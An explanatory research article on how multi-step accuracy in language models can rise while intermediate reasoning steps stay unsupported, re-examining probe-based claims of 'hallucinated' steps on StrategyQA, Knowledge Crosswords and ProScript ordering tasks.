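# Multi-step accuracy and hallucinated intermediate steps in language models: telling reasoning from fabrication

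## What a correct answer does and does not show about its steps

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Researchers often test these models on multi-step problems, which take several facts or operations to answer, such as a school arithmetic exercise, a route through a maze, or a question that links two encyclopedia entries. The usual score is multi-step accuracy, the share of full problems whose final answer is correct. It does not measure the intermediate steps, which are the facts, constraints or operations along the intended route to the answer. Many models now write out steps like these before they answer, in a text called a trace or chain of thought.

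When experimenters score answers and steps separately, they sometimes find that the answers become more accurate while the steps get no better or get worse. In some of the bad steps, the model hallucinates, stating something that contradicts the problem or the world, such as a road that isn't on the map. Other steps fail a test for less serious reasons, and much of the difficulty is in telling these steps from hallucinated ones.

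### Several routes to one answer

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without correctly following the intended steps. One such question is "What is the main international airport of the city where the football club IF Brommapojkarna has its headquarters?" The intended route runs from the club (A) to its city, Stockholm (B), and then to Stockholm Arlanda Airport (C). A model may derive the answer by taking both steps, or it may recall the answer because its training text contained the question. If the question is multiple choice and the other three airports are in London, Paris and Tokyo, the model only needs to know that the club is Swedish, and random guessing would still be right one time in four. A model can also reason soundly without going through Stockholm, for instance by using a page of directions from Arlanda to the club's ground. Finally, it can falsely state that the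 club is based in Uppsala and still give the right answer, because Arlanda is also the main airport near Uppsala.

Recall and elimination are shortcuts that reach the correct answer without going through the intended steps. Only the Uppsala case contains a hallucinated step, but the final answer is the same in every case.

In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their models often answered a question about A to C correctly but failed a separate question about A to B or B to C. They wrote that the model was either hallucinating the final answer or using some other method to solve the question.

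*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts. It distinguishes this from two other ways to reach a correct answer: memorization, which reproduces a text almost word for word, and "comprehension," which picks the right option through strong association. In one example, a question asks where Sammy might go to be where the people were, and a model can choose "populated areas" by word association, without any chain of steps. Because a correct answer can come from any of the three, the paper requires separate evidence for claims about reasoning and grades that evidence in levels. Level 0 reports only final answers. Level 1 adds the reasoning traces without testing them, which the paper still counts as weak evidence. At Level 2, a checker marks every step, and researchers report the result alongside accuracy.

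### Two ways of looking at a step

A single-step probe is a separate question that asks for one intermediate step, such as "In which city does IF Brommapojkarna have its headquarters?" Zhang and colleagues built some of their probes from a set of yes/no questions that its designers had already broken into parts. For example, "Does Adam Sandler skip celebrating Easter?" comes with one question about Sandler's religion and another about who celebrates Easter. A second language model then compared each reply with a list of facts.

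Probes work even on a model that writes no trace, but they test the model separately from the run that produced the answer. The model may pass the probe without having used the fact in that run, or fail because of the probe's wording and still get the fact right while solving the full problem. A model that relied on the stadium directions did not need to know the city. A failed probe therefore shows that the model answered one isolated question wrongly. It does not show that the model stated anything false on its way to the answer, so counting it as a hallucinated step would be a mistake.

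The other method is to read the trace and mark each step. This catches the Uppsala sentence, but it cannot catch what the model left unwritten, and it is limited by the checker's accuracy. Where a problem has strict rules, a program can check the steps, for example by looking up whether a stated connection exists in the graph. Nwadike and colleagues prefer such mechanical checks and treat another language model's assessment as weaker evidence.

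In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems with correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write an empty circular argument. Nine models, each able to solve at least 94.7% of the problems, then graded the results. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4% of the spoiled solutions as flawed, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5 and 25.2% for OpenAI's older o1. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that justified a count of 20 trucks by a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and credited the student with an equation the student hadn't written.

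A correct answer seems to be part of the reason model judges miss bad steps. In models whose internals they could access, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the valid answer with that of an invalid one, and a substantial share of the verdicts flipped. If that holds generally, model judges will miss bad steps mostly when the answer is correct, which is the case that matters here. The result is weaker evidence about fabricated steps, because the flaws tested were shuffled and deleted steps, and a grader that accepts a skipped step might still reject an invented one. People also missed flaws. On an easier set, 195 human graders caught 74.5% of the corrupted solutions and did about as well as chance on deleted steps.

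### True, valid, used

Checkers also differ in what they check. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, illustrate the main division with the step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the problem states that Einstein died in 1955, the step contradicts its source. If earlier steps instead say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step does not follow from them. Either fault can occur alone. Someone who starts from a false birth year of 1889 and correctly adds 76 gets 1965, which follows from the earlier steps but contradicts the source. If they add incorrectly, they may get 1955 by luck, which matches the source but does not follow from the earlier steps.

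A third property of a step is whether the answer depends on it. A step can be true and follow from the ones before it, yet have no effect on the answer. The obvious test is to change the step and see whether the answer changes. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) separately scores whether each step follows, whether the whole trace supports the answer, and whether altering a pivotal step alters the answer.

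Some of the terms used to describe these steps have more than one meaning. Lee and Hockenmaier find that "hallucination" is used both for any nonsensical or unsupported text and, more narrowly, for text that its source does not support. "Faithful" can mean true to the source and the earlier steps, or true to the computation inside the model. Trace validity is stricter than either, because it requires that every step follow the rules of the problem and that the steps together lead to the stated answer.

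The airport question shows why the labels matter. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) includes the longer original in a benchmark where models answer from passages supplied with the question. One model wrote that IF Brommapojkarna is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm. This is true, but it is not in the passages, so the annotators marked the step unfaithful. The step is a failure if the model is supposed to rely only on its documents, but the model did not make up a fact.

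Many wrong steps don't feed into the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps draw on which others in 1,260 traces from five models. In the models trained to write long traces, 79.6% of the erroneous steps never connected to the final answer, often because they belonged to an attempt that the model abandoned. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% into a wrong one. Models also repaired some errors. Where a trace explicitly corrected an earlier step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Language models both identified the links and judged the steps, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The links also describe how the steps relate in the text as a reader would see it, and they matched poorly with a measure of how strongly one step influences another inside the model.

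### Splitting a gain in two

Each problem falls into one of four cells, depending on whether all its steps pass the chosen test and whether the final answer is right.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All steps pass | S: supported correct answer | Steps in hand, problem failed |
| At least one step fails | U: unsupported correct answer | Failure on both counts |

S and U are shares of all problems. With single-step probes as the test, the upper right cell is the compositionality gap, the share of problems whose parts the model gets right while it gets the whole wrong. Every correct answer sits in S or in U, so

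accuracy = S + U, and change in accuracy = change in S + change in U.

Published measures fit into this table, but their names can be misleading about where. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports "derivation accuracy", which requires both a correct answer and correct operations, so it is a version of S. The "verified solution rate" of Nwadike and colleagues is the share of traces in which every step passes, whether or not the answer is right, so it covers the whole top row. Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the right answer, which is U divided by the bottom row. This is easily confused with the share of right answers that have at least one unfaithful step, which would be U divided by accuracy. The 49.5% is also not a general rate, because the team chose its 437 test traces for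 being hard to judge.

An invented example shows the split at work. A model takes the same 100 problems before and after some further training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| S (steps pass, answer right) | 30 | 28 |
| U (a step fails, answer right) | 20 | 36 |
| Steps pass, answer wrong | 15 | 12 |
| A step fails, answer wrong | 35 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 64% |

Accuracy rose by 14 points. S fell by 2 points and U rose by 16, so the whole gain consists of correct answers with at least one failed step. The unsupported share of correct answers rose from 40% before training to 56% after. These figures don't show how much of the 16-point rise came from lucky guesses, shortcuts, hallucinated steps that still led to the right answer, or good derivations that were wrongly scored as failing.

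### Guesses, long chains and hidden traffic

Random guessing gets an average of 50% of yes/no questions right, and 25% of questions with four options. A model that works out 40% of a set of yes/no questions and guesses the rest will therefore score about 70%, or 55% if each question has four options. Training can raise the score just by making a model guess more often. If a model used to reply "unknown" to a fifth of the yes/no questions and now guesses on those, it gains ten points on average without having learned any new facts. A model that guesses on two true/false probes will also get both right about a quarter of the time, so S is partly due to luck.

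Requiring every step to pass penalizes long solutions. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, all steps pass 64% of the time on a two-step problem but only 33% of the time on a five-step problem. U can therefore look alarming on long problems even if the model handles each step as well as it does on short ones. The effect is weaker when errors cluster in the same problems. The checker's mistakes compound in the same way, so a checker that wrongly fails 5% of good steps will reject 40% of flawless ten-step traces. One of the models that Lee and colleagues studied wrote an average of 456 segments per competition problem. If each segment were a step with a 99% chance of passing, only about one trace in a hundred would pass throughout. For this reason, Nwadike and colleagues also report a "step validity rate", the fraction of good steps in each trace, averaged over all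 traces. This measure penalizes long traces less, but a trace with one fatal error among fifty harmless steps still scores highly.

Net changes also don't show what happened to individual problems. In the invented example, S fell from 30 to 28. Two problems may have dropped out while the other 28 stayed, or all 30 may have dropped out and 28 different ones replaced them. An experimenter needs the marks for each problem before and after training to say that training turned derivations into guesses, or wrong answers into unsupported right ones.

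### What training rewards

These gains mostly come from further training of an existing model, and the kinds of training differ in whether they take the steps into account. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, including any steps they contain. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward also scores the steps, using a program or a second model trained to grade them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an outcome reward, with a program checking the answer.

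A common method for such training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Under an outcome reward, an answer's score applies to everything in it. If one correct answer went through Stockholm and the other through Uppsala, training reinforces both steps equally.

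Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, first with a reward for the answer (its word overlap with the reference answer, plus a penalty for bad format) and then with an added process reward for the fraction of steps that a marking model classified as faithful to the passages. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the answer-only reward raised the answer score on the multi-passage questions from 17.7 to 39.1, but the faithfulness of the steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. With the process reward, the answer score reached 40.1 and faithfulness reached 74.6. Under the answer-only reward, faithfulness also fell in the 8-billion model, from 78.3 to 76.1, but not in the 4-billion model.

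The same training run can therefore produce better answers and less faithful steps, at least at some sizes. The recovery under the process reward is harder to interpret, because the marking model was trained on labels that three judge models agreed on, and one of those judges also produced these faithfulness scores. Part of the rise may come from the trained model learning to write steps that this judge scores highly. Because the scores are averages over steps, they also cannot show how much of the extra accuracy belongs to S and how much to U.

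## Training on graph problems, tested on linked factual questions

A graph is a set of points (nodes) and the links between them (edges). A program can generate any number of graph problems and check every step of a solution, so training material is easy to produce. Questions that link several facts, like the airport question, have a similar structure. Zhang and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on abstract graph problems to see if they would get better at real questions of this kind. They then asked Qwen about the individual steps and concluded that any gains came more often from hallucination than from better reasoning, but their figures fit other explanations better.

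### Training with a penalty for invented edges

The training problems came from a benchmark that the same group introduced in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (2024). In a connectivity problem, the task is to determine whether any route links two nodes. In a shortest-path problem, each edge has a length and the task is to find the shortest route. The prompt lists the nodes and edges in ordinary sentences. Each type had 500 training problems and 500 test problems.

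Some runs began with SFT on worked solutions, and others started from the original model. The second stage used either GRPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers instead of new ones the model writes as it learns.

The outcome reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and a small bonus for the right format. The process reward added the average score of the steps. A correct step scored 0.05 and an incorrect one scored 0. A step that was hallucinated in the strict sense, meaning it mentioned a node or edge missing from the graph, scored −2.

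Because the reward averages over steps, the penalty shrinks as the trace gets longer. Suppose a trace has ten steps, one of them with an invented edge, and reaches the right answer. With a format bonus of 0.1, its reward is

0.1 + (9 × 0.05 − 2) / 10 + 1 = 0.945.

The same trace without the invented edge would get 1.15, and ten good steps with a wrong answer would get 0.15. The reward therefore discourages inventing edges somewhat, but it encourages correct answers much more strongly. In shortest-path problems, the full −2 also applied whenever the final route used a nonexistent edge, even under the outcome reward.

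On new graph problems, the training worked well. The table gives the average accuracy over the two problem types.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 23.2% |
| SFT | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO with outcome reward | 80.5% | 59.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO with process reward | 96.7% | 93.5% |

The process reward raised Llama's accuracy on the shortest-path problems from 0.6% to 93.2%. Its drop under the outcome reward is harder to interpret because some Llama runs collapsed during training. DPO added little to SFT. Guo, Li and colleagues also found in *G1* that reinforcement learning on synthetic graph tasks greatly improves graph reasoning.

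### Two sets of linked questions

Two of the real-world tests consist of linked factual questions that the model must answer from memory. StrategyQA contains 2,780 yes/no questions that Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected for *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* The wording of a question usually doesn't reveal the steps needed to answer it. For "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?", the steps are to find out what kind of battery a Prius uses, what that battery is made of, at what temperature the material melts, and whether a microwave can get that hot. Human annotators wrote out the steps for each question, nearly three on average.

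The second set comes from Ding, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Crosswords*. They took small networks of facts from YAGO, an encyclopedic database, and replaced some of the names with blanks. The solver has to fill the blanks so that every link in the network, called a constraint, is true. One problem has four constraints:

- Blank 2 acted in *Casper*.
- Blank 2 acted in *The Man Who Cried*.
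- Rose McGowan acted in blank 3.
- Blank 1 acted in *The Man Who Cried*.

In the original benchmark, each blank has its own list of candidates. Zhang and colleagues turned each problem into an ordinary multiple-choice question with four complete combinations:

| Option | Blank 1 | Blank 2 | Blank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brandon Routh | Christina Ricci | *Robinson Crusoe* (1997) |
| B | Marjorie Rambeau | Sinéad Cusack | *Robinson Crusoe* (1997) |
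| C | John Turturro | Christina Ricci | *Monkeybone* |
| D | Marjorie Rambeau | Christina Ricci | *Monkeybone* |

The correct answer is C.

### Little transfer from the graphs

Graph training barely helped on either set. The best graph training for Qwen was GRPO with the outcome reward and no SFT. It raised accuracy from 70.2% to 71.7% on StrategyQA and from 50.4% to 52.3% on Knowledge Crosswords, but neither gain was statistically significant. SFT on graph problems lowered accuracy to 61.5% on StrategyQA and to 26.8% on Knowledge Crosswords, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The Llama results were similar, and no graph training raised either score by more than 0.1 points.

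The study reports an average gain of about 13% across eight real-world tests, with significant improvements on five. Each gain is measured relative to the test's starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. After SFT and GRPO with the process reward, Llama's average gain was 36.5%. Almost all of it came from planning how to stack blocks, where accuracy rose from 7.4% to 37.0%, a relative gain of 400%. Five of the other seven scores fell, and the plain average of all eight fell from 45.3% to 40.7%. Trained models that scored higher on graph problems tended to have a slightly lower average on the real-world tests (a correlation of −0.34).

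The large gain on Knowledge Crosswords came from fine-tuning on real questions paired with correct answers, not from graph training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen model on 300, 1,200 or 6,000 of these examples, divided equally among six sets of questions, so Knowledge Crosswords supplied 50, 200 or 1,000 of them. With 6,000 examples, accuracy on Knowledge Crosswords rose to 78.5%. Adding graph training afterwards made no significant improvement, and after fine-tuning on 300 examples it lowered accuracy there from 57.9% to 44.9%.

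### The gain in four cells

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen on the individual steps of each problem. For StrategyQA, they used the annotators' sub-questions. For Knowledge Crosswords, they filled every blank with its correct name and asked whether each resulting statement was true or false. The table below uses these results to split accuracy into supported (S) and unsupported (U) correct answers. All figures are percentages of the 1,000 test problems in each set.

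| Training of Qwen | StrategyQA: S | U | Accuracy | Knowledge Crosswords: S | U | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 37.7 | 70.2 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| SFT on graphs | 26.5 | 35.0 | 61.5 | 0.2 | 26.6 | 26.8 |
| Best graph reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 38.9 | 71.7 | 1.5 | 50.8 | 52.3 |
| SFT on 300 real examples | 28.2 | 42.6 | 70.8 | 3.4 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| SFT on 1,200 real examples | 22.1 | 47.7 | 69.8 | 9.0 | 56.4 | 65.4 |
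| SFT on 6,000 real examples | 21.3 | 46.9 | 68.2 | 6.6 | 71.9 | 78.5 |

On StrategyQA, SFT on the 6,000 real examples lowered accuracy by 2 points, while S fell by 11.2 points and U rose by 9.2. The unsupported share of correct answers rose from 54% to 69%.

On Knowledge Crosswords, accuracy rose by 28.1 points, 6.1 in S and 22.0 in U, so about 78% of the gain was unsupported. The unsupported share of all correct answers still fell, from 99% to 92%, because almost every correct answer had already been unsupported. U's share of the gain also varied with the amount of training. It was 61% with 300 examples and 43% with 1,200. Between 1,200 and 6,000 examples, accuracy rose by another 13.1 points even though S fell by 2.4 points.

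Zhang and colleagues concluded that "performance increases, if any, are more often caused by multi-step hallucination". They drew a similar but more cautious conclusion from a third test, in which models put everyday actions in order. They also did not rule out other ways of reaching the answer.

Their second finding was that models often fail the full problem even when they get its parts right. They report that this happened on 25% to 46% of the StrategyQA problems whose single steps were all correct, but those percentages match the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. As a share of all problems whose single steps were correct, the range is about 21% to 32%. Some of these failures may not involve wrong reasoning. In the example they print, the model correctly said that Christians celebrate Easter and that Adam Sandler is Jewish, but when asked whether Sandler skips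 Easter, it replied that it could find no specific information. The scoring counts declining to draw a conclusion the same as drawing a wrong one.

### How well do the probes predict the answer?

If the model needed the probed facts, it should do much worse on problems where it fails a probe than on problems where it passes them all. The same four cells give its accuracy on both kinds of problem.

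| Training of Qwen | StrategyQA: all probes pass | At least one fails | Knowledge Crosswords: all probes pass | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 66% | 42% (5 of 12) | 51% |
| SFT on 300 real examples | 75% | 68% | 87% (34 of 39) | 57% |
| SFT on 1,200 real examples | 77% | 67% | 74% (90 of 122) | 64% |
| SFT on 6,000 real examples | 77% | 65% | 90% (66 of 73) | 78% |

In StrategyQA, the model is 7 to 13 points more accurate on questions where it passes the probes. The probed facts seem to matter somewhat, but the model does well above chance without them. If the untuned model knew the answers to some of the questions with a failed probe and guessed at random on the others, it would have to know about a third of the answers to reach 66% on these questions. About half of U would then be lucky guesses, and the rest would be based on information that the probes missed.

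Knowledge Crosswords provides stronger evidence against lucky fabrication. A made-up fact unrelated to the truth should lead to the right option about one time in four. After SFT on 6,000 real examples, the model chose correctly on 78% of the problems where it had failed a probe. By the same calculation, to score this well it would need to know the answer to about 70% of these problems and guess on the rest. "Hallucination" is a poor name for answers that are right this often, even if the model can't confirm every fact behind them.

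Failed probes were also not much more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. The untuned model failed at least one probe on 99.0% of the Knowledge Crosswords problems it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong. In StrategyQA, SFT on 6,000 real examples lowered the share of problems that passed from 46% to 31% among correct answers, and from 36% to 19% among wrong ones. The model got worse at the probes whether its answers were right or wrong, so the growth in U doesn't indicate a new way of reaching correct answers.

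### Why so many probes failed

Every statement in the Knowledge Crosswords probes contains the correct names, so the right answer is always "true". A model that always outputs "true" would pass every probe, and a model that tends to output "false" would fail nearly every problem regardless of the facts it has learned.

Each problem has about 6.6 constraints on average, and one "false" is enough to fail it. Answering each probe by coin flip would pass about 1.0% of the problems. The untuned model passed 1.2%, so its failed probes on this test are very little evidence of what it knew. After SFT on 6,000 real examples, it passed 7.3%, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 67% per probe if the replies are independent.

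Some models do lean towards negative replies. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models legal texts to classify, first with two neutral options and then as yes/no questions. In English, Llama-3.1-8B chose the second option 479 times out of 3,394 when its label was neutral, and 1,391 times when its label was "no". Most of the models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed with a statement, where "no" means agreement. Braun did not test Qwen, the questions did not use the words "true" and "false", and the pattern did not hold in German or Polish. Still, this kind of bias would produce the failures seen here. Zhang's team could have checked for it by also asking about statements with wrong names filled in, since a model that knows the facts should reply "true" more often to the correct statements.

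The rise in S from 0.5% to 6.6% is not clear evidence of more knowledge either. One sixth of the real training examples were true/false questions about facts from Wikipedia, and training on them may have made the model more willing to say "true".

The StrategyQA probes are open questions, so a model can't pass them just by agreeing. But Zhang and colleagues skipped any sub-question that refers back to an earlier answer, such as "What type of material is #1 made out of?" For the Prius question, only "What kind of battery does a Toyota Prius use?" would remain. A model could pass this probe and still get the full question wrong because it didn't know the melting point. The results would count that as a failure to combine known facts, although the model was missing one of the facts.

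Correct replies can also fail, because the judge model checked whether each reply appeared in StrategyQA's list of supporting facts. For the Sandler question, the list includes the facts that Sandler is Jewish and that religious Jews do not celebrate Easter. It doesn't mention Christians, the correct reply to the probe about who celebrates Easter. The judge model evidently accepted that reply, but a stricter reading of the list would have failed it.

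This dependence on the judge may explain part of the drop after SFT on real examples. StrategyQA's training answers are just "yes" or "no", and a model that has learned to reply this briefly could do badly on an open question about a fact it still knows. The model could also have lost some of its knowledge. Readers can't tell which happened from the published totals and would need to see the failed replies.

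These questions can also have more than one valid reasoning path. When Geva and colleagues had two people break down the same 50 questions, the two took different paths on five of them. An early language model, trained on questions of this type and given only the question, with no retrieved text and no written steps, answered 63.6% correctly. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 53.9%. The model's accuracy is close to Qwen's when Qwen fails a probe.

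### Choosing the best of four options

Solving a Knowledge Crosswords problem would take less knowledge than passing the probes, even if the probes were perfect. Ding and colleagues kept only networks for which they could find exactly one valid combination, so each wrong option breaks at least one constraint. Someone who spots a broken constraint in each of the three wrong options can choose the right one without confirming any of its facts.

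In the film problem, two facts are enough to find the answer. Rose McGowan was not in the 1997 *Robinson Crusoe*, which eliminates A and B. Options C and D differ only in blank 1, and Marjorie Rambeau died in 1970, three decades before *The Man Who Cried* came out, so D is out, leaving C. Qwen chose C but failed the probe on whether Christina Ricci had acted in *The Man Who Cried*. Zhang and colleagues present this as a case of hallucination or unexplainable intermediate steps. But Ricci also appears in A and D, so that fact could not have helped the model choose C over either.

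The model may not even need to be sure that an option is wrong. Suppose it puts the chance that Turturro acted in *The Man Who Cried* at 40%, and the chance that Rambeau did at 5%. It would reply "false" to a probe about Turturro alone, because 40% is below the threshold for replying "true". It would still pick C over D in the multiple-choice question, which only requires it to rank the options correctly.

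How easy it is to eliminate wrong options depends on how they were made. Ding and colleagues built easy, medium and hard versions of the problems. In the easy version, a wrong name only has to be of the right type, such as another actor for a blank that needs an actor. In the medium version, it must also come from the same neighbourhood of the database. Only the hard version requires it to satisfy at least one of the constraints that link its blank to a known name. Hard problems make up just 17% of the set.

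A test with GPT-3.5 suggests that models tend to choose the best available option without checking all the constraints. Ding and colleagues removed the correct option and told the model to reply "none of the above" if no combination worked. It did so on 14.0% of the easy problems and 3.1% of the hard ones, and otherwise usually filled in the blanks with wrong names. These rates may not apply to Qwen, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and the test used the original format, with separate options for each blank. Running the same test on the four-option version would help show whether a model is verifying its answer or only ranking the options.

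The options in a multiple-choice question can also give away the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a question in which "soda can" is the correct choice and the others are styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that sees only the options might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) looked at traces from models that had to answer without seeing the question. Some used shallow cues, while others recalled facts or tried to reconstruct the missing question. On one set of science questions, the reconstructions matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly.

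SFT could teach a model to exploit such cues, since it rewards picking the right option for any reason. Running the fine-tuned Qwen on the options alone would measure how much this contributed to the 78.5%. At least one crude cue fails in the film problem, where choosing the option whose names recur most often among the four gives D, a wrong answer.

SFT may also have taught the model some of the answers. The 2,101 Knowledge Crosswords problems come from only 873 networks, and the easy, medium and hard versions of a network share the same correct names. If Zhang and colleagues split the problems at random without keeping these versions together, about 4% of the test problems would have had another version among the 50 training examples. With 200 examples the figure would be about 14%, and with 1,000 about 60%. This overlap can't explain much of the 7.5-point rise in accuracy with the first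 50 examples. It could explain more of the gain between 200 and 1,000 examples, when U rose by 15.5 points while S fell, as one might expect if the model had learned which names go together without learning to confirm each fact.

The four cells don't distinguish elimination, ranking, cues and recall from one another, or from ordinary reasoning that failed the probes. The paper does not use the probes to check statements in the model's traces, so none of the 22 points in U is a documented case of a hallucinated step. After SFT on answers alone, the model may not have written any steps for these questions.

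### When the facts are in the prompt

Training on synthetic problems has improved both answers and steps in a different setting. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train four small models on several kinds of generated problems. One kind asked questions about fictional people, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The prompt included articles about all 25 people in the fictional world, and the reward depended only on the final answers.

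The models then did better on five sets of multi-step questions that supplied the relevant passages along with distracting ones. Training on the fictional people raised the scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, by 56% to 131% relative to its starting scores. The traces also contained more of the correct intermediate answers as training went on. A correct name in a trace doesn't prove that the model used it, but the traces are more direct evidence about the steps than a separate probe. SFT on worked solutions improved performance on the synthetic problems but not on the real questions, much as SFT on graphs had not helped Qwen and Llama.

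The results may differ because the models had to get the facts from different places. Kabra and colleagues put the facts in the prompt during both training and testing, so the model only had to learn to find and connect them. StrategyQA and Knowledge Crosswords, as Zhang's team used them, require the model to recall facts such as who acted in a film or what a battery is made of, which practice on abstract graphs can't teach it.

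## Putting everyday actions in order

Zhang and colleagues also compared whole problems with their parts on a test that needs no knowledge of films or batteries. The model has to put a shuffled list of actions in order to reach an everyday goal. After fine-tuning on real examples, Qwen was much better at ordering the whole list than at answering questions about single pairs of actions. They "cautiously" concluded that "performance gains rise from more severe hallucination". This is their most direct statement of the claim, but the scores don't show that any hallucination occurred, and the gap has several likelier explanations.

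### Fetching a glass of milk

The problems come from ProScript (Sakaguchi, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 6,414 everyday plans. Crowd workers listed five to seven essential actions for each goal and marked which had to come before which. Some actions can go in either order, such as gathering ingredients and turning on the oven, so several sequences may satisfy the same plan. Every plan also has two added steps, a decision to pursue the goal at the start and the goal itself at the end.

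For the goal "Get glass of milk", the full task lists nine steps and asks for the complete sequence. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the model answered:

decide to get a glass of milk → walk toward the kitchen → open the fridge → close the fridge → retrieve the milk → retrieve a glass → pour the milk → put the milk back

The model closed the fridge before taking out the milk, and it left out the final step, "Get glass of milk". The sequence satisfied six of the plan's nine before/after constraints. The full-task score is the share of constraints satisfied across all the plans. Unlike multi-step accuracy, it includes credit for partly correct plans, so a score of 85% doesn't show how many plans were entirely correct.

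Each probe tests one ordering constraint. In one, step 1 is "retrieve the milk from the fridge", step 2 is "open the door to the fridge", and the question is whether doing step 1 before step 2 is the right order. The model wrongly answered "Yes". It got five of the nine probes right.

| Training of Qwen | Probes | Full task | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 59.2% | +1.7 | 0.046 |
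| SFT on graphs | 62.7% | 48.8% | −13.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| Best graph reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 60.5% | +3.2 | 0.0001 |
| SFT on 300 real examples | 60.7% | 72.9% | +12.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵² |
| SFT on 1,200 real examples | 61.3% | 79.5% | +18.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹²³ |
| SFT on 6,000 real examples | 68.1% | 85.1% | +17.0 | 1 × 10⁻¹²⁴ |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two scores were really equal. The test overstates the certainty because it treats every constraint as independent, when all the constraints in a plan depend on the same sequence. The overstatement hardly matters for the large gaps, but the 1.7-point gap in the untuned model could easily be noise.

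Zhang and colleagues expected single steps to be easier than the full problem, or at least no harder, because language models have limited ability in multi-step reasoning. When the model did better on the full task than on single steps, they took this as a sign that it was producing good sequences without properly understanding the steps.

### The false statement is in the probe

The answer to an ordering task includes the relations being probed, whereas the answer to the airport question may not mention the city, which is an intermediate fact. In the model's milk sequence, opening the fridge correctly comes before taking out the milk, but the probe reply reverses the two. The model has contradicted itself, and the error is in the probe reply.

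A full-task score above the probe score therefore means the model got more of these relations right when it wrote the sequence. To show that hallucination had increased, Zhang's team would need to find more false statements in the sequences or in the reasoning written before them. The sequences contained fewer errors after SFT on real examples, and the paper reports no check of the reasoning.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. The model may be reproducing familiar routines without inferring why one action has to precede another. This shortcut could fail in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it wouldn't require fabrication.

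The evidence for graph training is weaker still. The best graph reinforcement learning raised the full-task score by only 1.3 points over the untuned model, which isn't statistically significant by the same kind of test (p is about 0.12).

### What a single sequence can satisfy

Zhang and colleagues don't print the nine constraints for the milk plan, but a reasonable set would be:

1. Decide before walking to the kitchen.
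2. Walk to the kitchen before getting a glass.
3. Walk to the kitchen before opening the fridge.
4. Open the fridge before taking out the milk.
5. Get a glass before pouring.
6. Take out the milk before pouring.
7. Pour before putting the milk back.
8. Put the milk back before closing the fridge.
9. Close the fridge before the final step, "Get glass of milk".

(Their own list must differ slightly, since the printed answer would satisfy seven of these.)

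Suppose a model has learned only the order of the rough stages, which are deciding, fetching things, pouring, tidying up and reaching the goal. Within each stage, it orders the steps at random. Its sequence will always satisfy constraints 1, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and will satisfy half of the other four on average, for an average score of 7 out of 9, or 78%. A fully random sequence would average 50%.

But with the same rough knowledge, the model would also get 78% of the probes right on average, if it guessed whenever that knowledge didn't settle the answer. So settling many pairs at once doesn't create a gap by itself. Something else must be improving the model's performance on the full task or lowering it on the probes.

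### Learning how the task works

Some of the improvement probably came from learning ProScript's conventions. The published p-values imply about 7,000 constraints in the 1,000 test plans, or seven per plan, so at least one constraint in seven involves the final step. If the untuned model usually left that step out, as in the printed answer, learning to include it could have added about 14 of the 25.9 points gained from SFT on 6,000 real examples.

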